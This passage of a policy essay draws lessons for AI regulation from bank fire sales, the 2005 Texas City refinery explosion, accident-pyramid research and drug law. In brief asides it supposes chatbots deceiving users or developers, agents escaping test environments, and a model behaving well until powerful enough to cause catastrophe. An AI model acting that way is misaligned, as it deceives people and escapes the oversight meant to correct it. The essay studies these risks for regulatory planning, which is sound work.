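| Step | Assets | Debt | Capital | Capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| Prices fall by 2% | 98 | 92 | 6 | 6.1% |
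| The bank sells 23 and repays debt | 75 | 69 | 6 | 8% |
| Other banks' sales cut prices by another 3% | 72.75 | 69 | 3.75 | 5.2% |

If no other bank were selling, this bank would be safe again at the third step, so a supervisor who looked only at this bank would approve of the sale. But suppose ten banks hold the same securities and each sells 23 at about the same time, which pushes the price down by another 3%. Each bank now has less capital than before it sold anything and must sell about 26 more, which lowers the price again in what economists call a fire sale.

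A supervisor of the whole system would want to know how many banks held the same securities. It might also make banks build up extra capital in good years and let them use it in bad ones, so they didn't all have to sell at once. Governments added both kinds of supervision after the crisis. The United States set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, Britain gave a similar job to a committee of the Bank of England, and international rules introduced an adjustable capital buffer and higher requirements for the largest banks.

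Some of the capacity built for routine bank supervision carried over well to the financial crisis. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies used more than 150 examiners, supervisors and economists to test the 19 largest American bank holding companies against the same hypothetical recession. The agencies already employed these people, who had been examining one bank at a time. Within about ten weeks the agencies told ten of the companies to raise a total of $75 billion. Nobody could have recruited and trained that many people in that time, or got into the banks' books so quickly without existing legal powers.

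Other parts of the system had no suitable supervisor. A subsidiary of the insurer AIG had promised to cover huge losses on mortgage securities. The federal agency responsible for AIG as a whole was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks. The government had to rescue AIG, initially with an $85 billion loan, and Congress later abolished the agency.

The crisis also offers an argument for regulating present harms. A 1994 consumer-protection law let the Federal Reserve restrict abusive mortgages from any lender, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that regulators had "ample power" in many areas and chose not to use it. It singled out the Fed's failure to set standards for mortgages. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, and one blamed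 government housing policy instead.

If the majority was right, protecting borrowers would also have helped protect the financial system, because the two harms had the same cause. A bad mortgage first hurts the family that can't repay it, and then the banks that own it. Discrimination by a hiring tool has no such connection to a cyberattack. A chatbot that deceives its users might be a closer parallel, if the fault that causes this could also lead it to deceive its developer.

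Systemic risk has an equivalent in AI. If thousands of companies run agents built on the same model, testing one agent may not show what happens when all of them react to the same event.

### Oil refining: counting the wrong accidents

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into an old drum that vented to the air, and it erupted from the top. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injuring about 180.

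The refinery had been getting safer by the usual measure, its recordable injury rate. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the 2004 rate was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the industry average. Three workers died in accidents there that year, but a death counts the same as any other recordable injury in that rate.

At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's January 2007 report distinguishes between personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person, and process safety, which concerns releases of dangerous materials that can kill many. The panel found that BP had improved personal safety at its five American refineries but had not emphasised process safety. Managers had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence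 that the machinery was safe.

For example, suppose a refinery has 50 injuries a year, mostly from falls and cuts, and a 1 in 50 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Better boots and training cut the injuries by 60%, to 20 a year, but explosions would still kill an average of 0.3 people a year.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a related mistake. It had the legal power it needed, having issued a rule on process safety in 1992 after a series of explosions. But it mostly chose sites for inspection by their injury rates, which reflect everyday accidents rather than the risk of catastrophic ones, so it tended to pass over refineries like Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board found that between 1995 and 2005 OSHA carried out only nine of its most thorough planned process safety inspections nationwide, none of them at a refinery.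 OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

The idea behind these figures goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a pyramid. Many safety managers inferred that preventing accidents at the bottom would prevent a proportionate number at the top.

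That inference requires small and large accidents to have the same causes, and a ratio can't establish this. A refinery might have 29 cut fingers for every major injury even if the cuts and the explosions had unrelated causes. Critics also point out that the ratio varies widely with the hazard. For example, falls from a roof are much more likely to kill than falls on a wet floor.

There is still some evidence for common causes. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found broadly similar patterns of causes. Linda Bellamy studied thousands of Dutch workplace accidents and concluded in 2015 that small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones if investigators compare accidents involving the same hazard.

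Texas City supports Bellamy's view. The refinery's injury rate gave no warning of the explosion, but earlier incidents involving the drum did. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight serious ones between 1994 and 2004. In six, the drum released flammable vapour near the ground that could have exploded if ignited. OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then dropped the citation. The refining industry has since adopted a separate pyramid for process safety, in which companies count leaks and failures of safety equipment.

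For AI, a fall in complaints about biased or rude chatbots would therefore be weak evidence that a catastrophic cyberattack had become less likely. Agents that escape from their test environments are much more like the vapour from the drum.

### Who had to move first

Existing staff helped in the drug and banking crises, but they were much more effective when the law required companies to come to them before selling a product. From 1938 a drug company had to send the FDA its evidence before selling a new drug, so a reviewer with doubts could delay the drug while she asked for more. The EPA, by contrast, had to build a case that could survive in court while companies kept selling the chemical in question. Californian and federal regulators are in a similar position to the EPA with frontier models, because a developer doesn't need their permission to train or release one.

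Regulators also had to watch for the right risks. OSHA and the bank supervisors had legal powers and experienced inspectors, but their routine work focused them on individual injuries and individual banks. The 2009 stress tests are encouraging because officials redirected existing staff within weeks. An agency that regulates present AI harms might be equally useful in a crisis if it already had access to developers, but it would be less likely to foresee the crisis.

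Having a bill ready helped. The drug laws Congress passed in 1938 and 1962 were amended versions of bills drafted before the disasters. This is a good reason to draft frontier AI legislation early, though an agency that works on present harms needn't be the one to draft it. The disasters also affected what legislators were willing to pass, so even a well-prepared agency could not choose its own powers.

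Four histories can't establish general rules, particularly when the cases are famous for their disasters. If modest early rules had prevented a catastrophe in another industry, there would be no inquiry report about it. Different cases, such as aviation or nuclear power, might point to other conditions. In 2004 the drum in Texas City was one of many old pieces of equipment at a large refinery, so it was harder to see then than it is now that the drum mattered more than the sprained wrists.

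The regulators in these histories also had time to learn. The FDA had 24 years between its first premarket law and its second, while the best AI models change every few months. After each disaster, society could still investigate and legislate. FDA inspectors recovered almost 98% of the elixir, but it would be impossible to recover published model weights in the same way.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, point out that American nuclear regulators revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but that people who worry about losing control of AI often expect no second chance. They suggest that most AI failures so far have been gradual and observable, so regulators could improve safety before the most dangerous systems appear. This is plausible for escapes and break-ins, which have already happened on a small scale. Learning from earlier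 failures offers less protection against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
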